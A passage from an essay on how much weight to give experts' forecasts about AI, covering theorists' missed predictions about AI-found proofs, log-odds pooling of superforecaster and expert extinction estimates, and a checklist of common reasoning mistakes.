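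Two of the six misses are Fortnow's chasm and his 2022 remark about checking proofs. Another is Aaronson's view of the matrix problem. The other three are Gasarch's expectations about Unique Games, the Erdős–Turán conjecture and a bound in number colouring that he was surprised to see proved. Another assumption is that three people's misses are evidence about theorists in general, and Fortnow's chasm was more of an argument than a forecast. The six misses raise the false dismissal rate from 30% to 56% if they are independent, but only to 36% if they count as one.

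The six misses are probably closer to one independent miss. All six happened because AI suddenly became good at finding proofs, and nearly all the proofs came from two companies' models within a few months. Even the two companies' separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP use techniques that seem similar to each other, according to Aaronson. This shared cause makes the misses weaker evidence of poor judgment among theorists, but the starting credence should still account for AI's ability to find proofs, because that ability can also be applied to the next problem.

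Putting these figures into the dismissal formula gives:

| Starting credence | After Fortnow, six misses counted as one | After Fortnow, counted as six | After both men, counted as one | After both men, counted as six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 6.5% | 8.2% | 12% |
| 40% | 21% | 29% | 35% | 45% |

Fortnow's and Aaronson's verdicts nearly cancel out, so a listener who hears both should end up close to her original view. Fortnow's verdict may deserve even less weight than the table gives it. He says his beliefs about P versus NP "have not wavered even in this AI age". If he would have said this whether or not a proof was near, his statement is no evidence either way, and the listener should consider only his reasons. In his favour, he did examine the VP ≠ VNP proof and explain why it hadn't changed his mind.

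The range also shows how much bolder Fortnow's claim is than a prediction that no proof is near. If the chance of a proof is 8% in every five-year period from now on, the chance of one within 25 years is 34%. At 35% per period, it is 88%. So someone can think a proof by 2031 is unlikely and still expect one in Fortnow's lifetime.

The result depends most on the starting credence. Raising it from 2% to 40% multiplies the result by about 20, while counting the misses as six instead of one never raises it by more than about 60%. A published proof would settle the dispute, and the version with a deadline will be settled by the end of 2031. An earlier sign could come from two easier problems that Fortnow named in June and said people would also fail to solve. One is to show that SAT, the more general form of 3-SAT, has no algorithm whose running time grows no faster than the square of the problem's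 size. The other is to show that randomness can't save a program more than a certain amount of time. If AI proves either, it will have found a way to reason about ordinary programs, and Fortnow's remaining argument will be much weaker.

### Pooling two estimates of extinction

On catastrophe, the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 3%. These figures measure what people thought four years ago, not the risk itself, and the same people might answer differently today.

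Aaronson thinks that events since then should have changed sceptics' minds. He complains of a "shell game" in which people respond to each new achievement by denying that they ever doubted it, then name another that would really impress them. That is a fair complaint about anyone who does it, and a good reason to ignore that person's next claim about what AI will never do. But he concludes that the rest of our lives will mostly revolve around AI, for better or worse, and someone who gives extinction a 0.38% chance can agree with that.

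A listener who trusts the superforecasters and the experts equally could average 0.38% and 3% to get 1.7%. But a plain average takes little notice of how small the smaller figure is. If the superforecasters had said 0.0038%, it would still be 1.5%. Averaging the *log-odds* avoids this. The odds are the probability divided by one minus the probability, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

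- 0.38% has log-odds of −5.57.
- 3% has log-odds of −3.48.
- Their average is −4.52, which converts back to 1.1%.

If the listener gives the experts two thirds of the weight because they did better on the tournament's AI questions, the weighted average of the log odds is −4.17, or a probability of 1.5%. Cutting the superforecasters' weight by a third raises her estimate by less than half a percentage point.

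She could go further by using the four AI results to set the weights. They favoured the experts by about 5 to 1, if their misses had a correlation of 0.5, and using that ratio as the weights gives 2.1%. Ignoring the superforecasters completely would give only 3%, because no change of weights can produce a figure outside the range that the two groups gave. The tournament found no clear link between short-range accuracy and estimates of risk, so equal weights are a reasonable default, and a listener who departs from them is making an assumption.

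### What carry-over would have to mean

Assuming that the same bias affects both kinds of forecast would make a much larger difference. The listener should then correct the estimates instead of reweighting them. On the four AI results, raising the superforecasters' average of 9.7% to the calibrated 50% multiplies the odds by 9.3, and raising the experts' 24.6% to 50% multiplies them by 3.1. Applying these multipliers to the odds of extinction raises the superforecasters' estimate from 0.38% to 3.4% and the experts' from 3% to 8.7%.

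| What carries over from capability to risk | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so both groups get equal weight | 1.1% |
| Some accuracy, so the experts get two thirds of the weight | 1.5% |
| Accuracy at the full ratio of 5 to 1 | 2.1% |
| The bias itself, with both groups corrected and given equal weight | 5.5% |

The figure in the last row is five times the figure in the first, but it depends on an assumption with little support. The corrections come from four related results about test scores and mathematics, and the same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology.

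A more defensible correction would change only the part of the estimate that concerns capability. Its effect depends on why the estimate was low. Suppose a superforecaster's 0.38% already includes a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in nearly all economically relevant fields, as the median sceptic estimated in the 2023 project. If extinction requires AI that capable, raising the 90% to 100% increases the total only to 0.42%. The correction would be far larger for someone who thought such AI would almost certainly never exist.

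This dispute depends most on whether the bias in people's forecasts of AI's capabilities carries over to their forecasts of its harms. Dated forecasts of harm could show whether it does, if the people who made them also forecast capabilities. Many such forecasts come due in 2030. If the harms they gave a 10% chance happen about half the time, it will be reasonable to raise their other risk estimates. If about one in ten happens, their mistakes about capabilities did not carry over. Either result would settle the dispute for ordinary harms but leave some doubt about extinction.

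### A checklist of mistakes

| Mistake | How it shows in an argument |
|---|---|
| Relying on a remembered quotation | The line has no date, no source and no surrounding sentences |
| Treating a low probability as a denial | Someone who said 10% "said it would never happen" |
| Collecting only failures | Every example is a miss, and nobody says how many judgments the experts made |
| Confusing what is true with when people will show it | A wrong belief about a theorem counts against a forecast of when its proof will come |
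| Counting one mistake many times | The examples share a premise, a cause or a few months of 2026 |
| Reversing an expert instead of discounting her | "They say it's impossible, so it will probably happen" |
| Dropping an adviser without comparing her with another | The argument ends with "don't listen to them" and names nobody who did better |
| Carrying a record from capability to risk | A test score leads straight to a probability of disaster |
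| Hiding the starting credence | The conclusion is a precise percentage, but nobody says what it was before the expert spoke |
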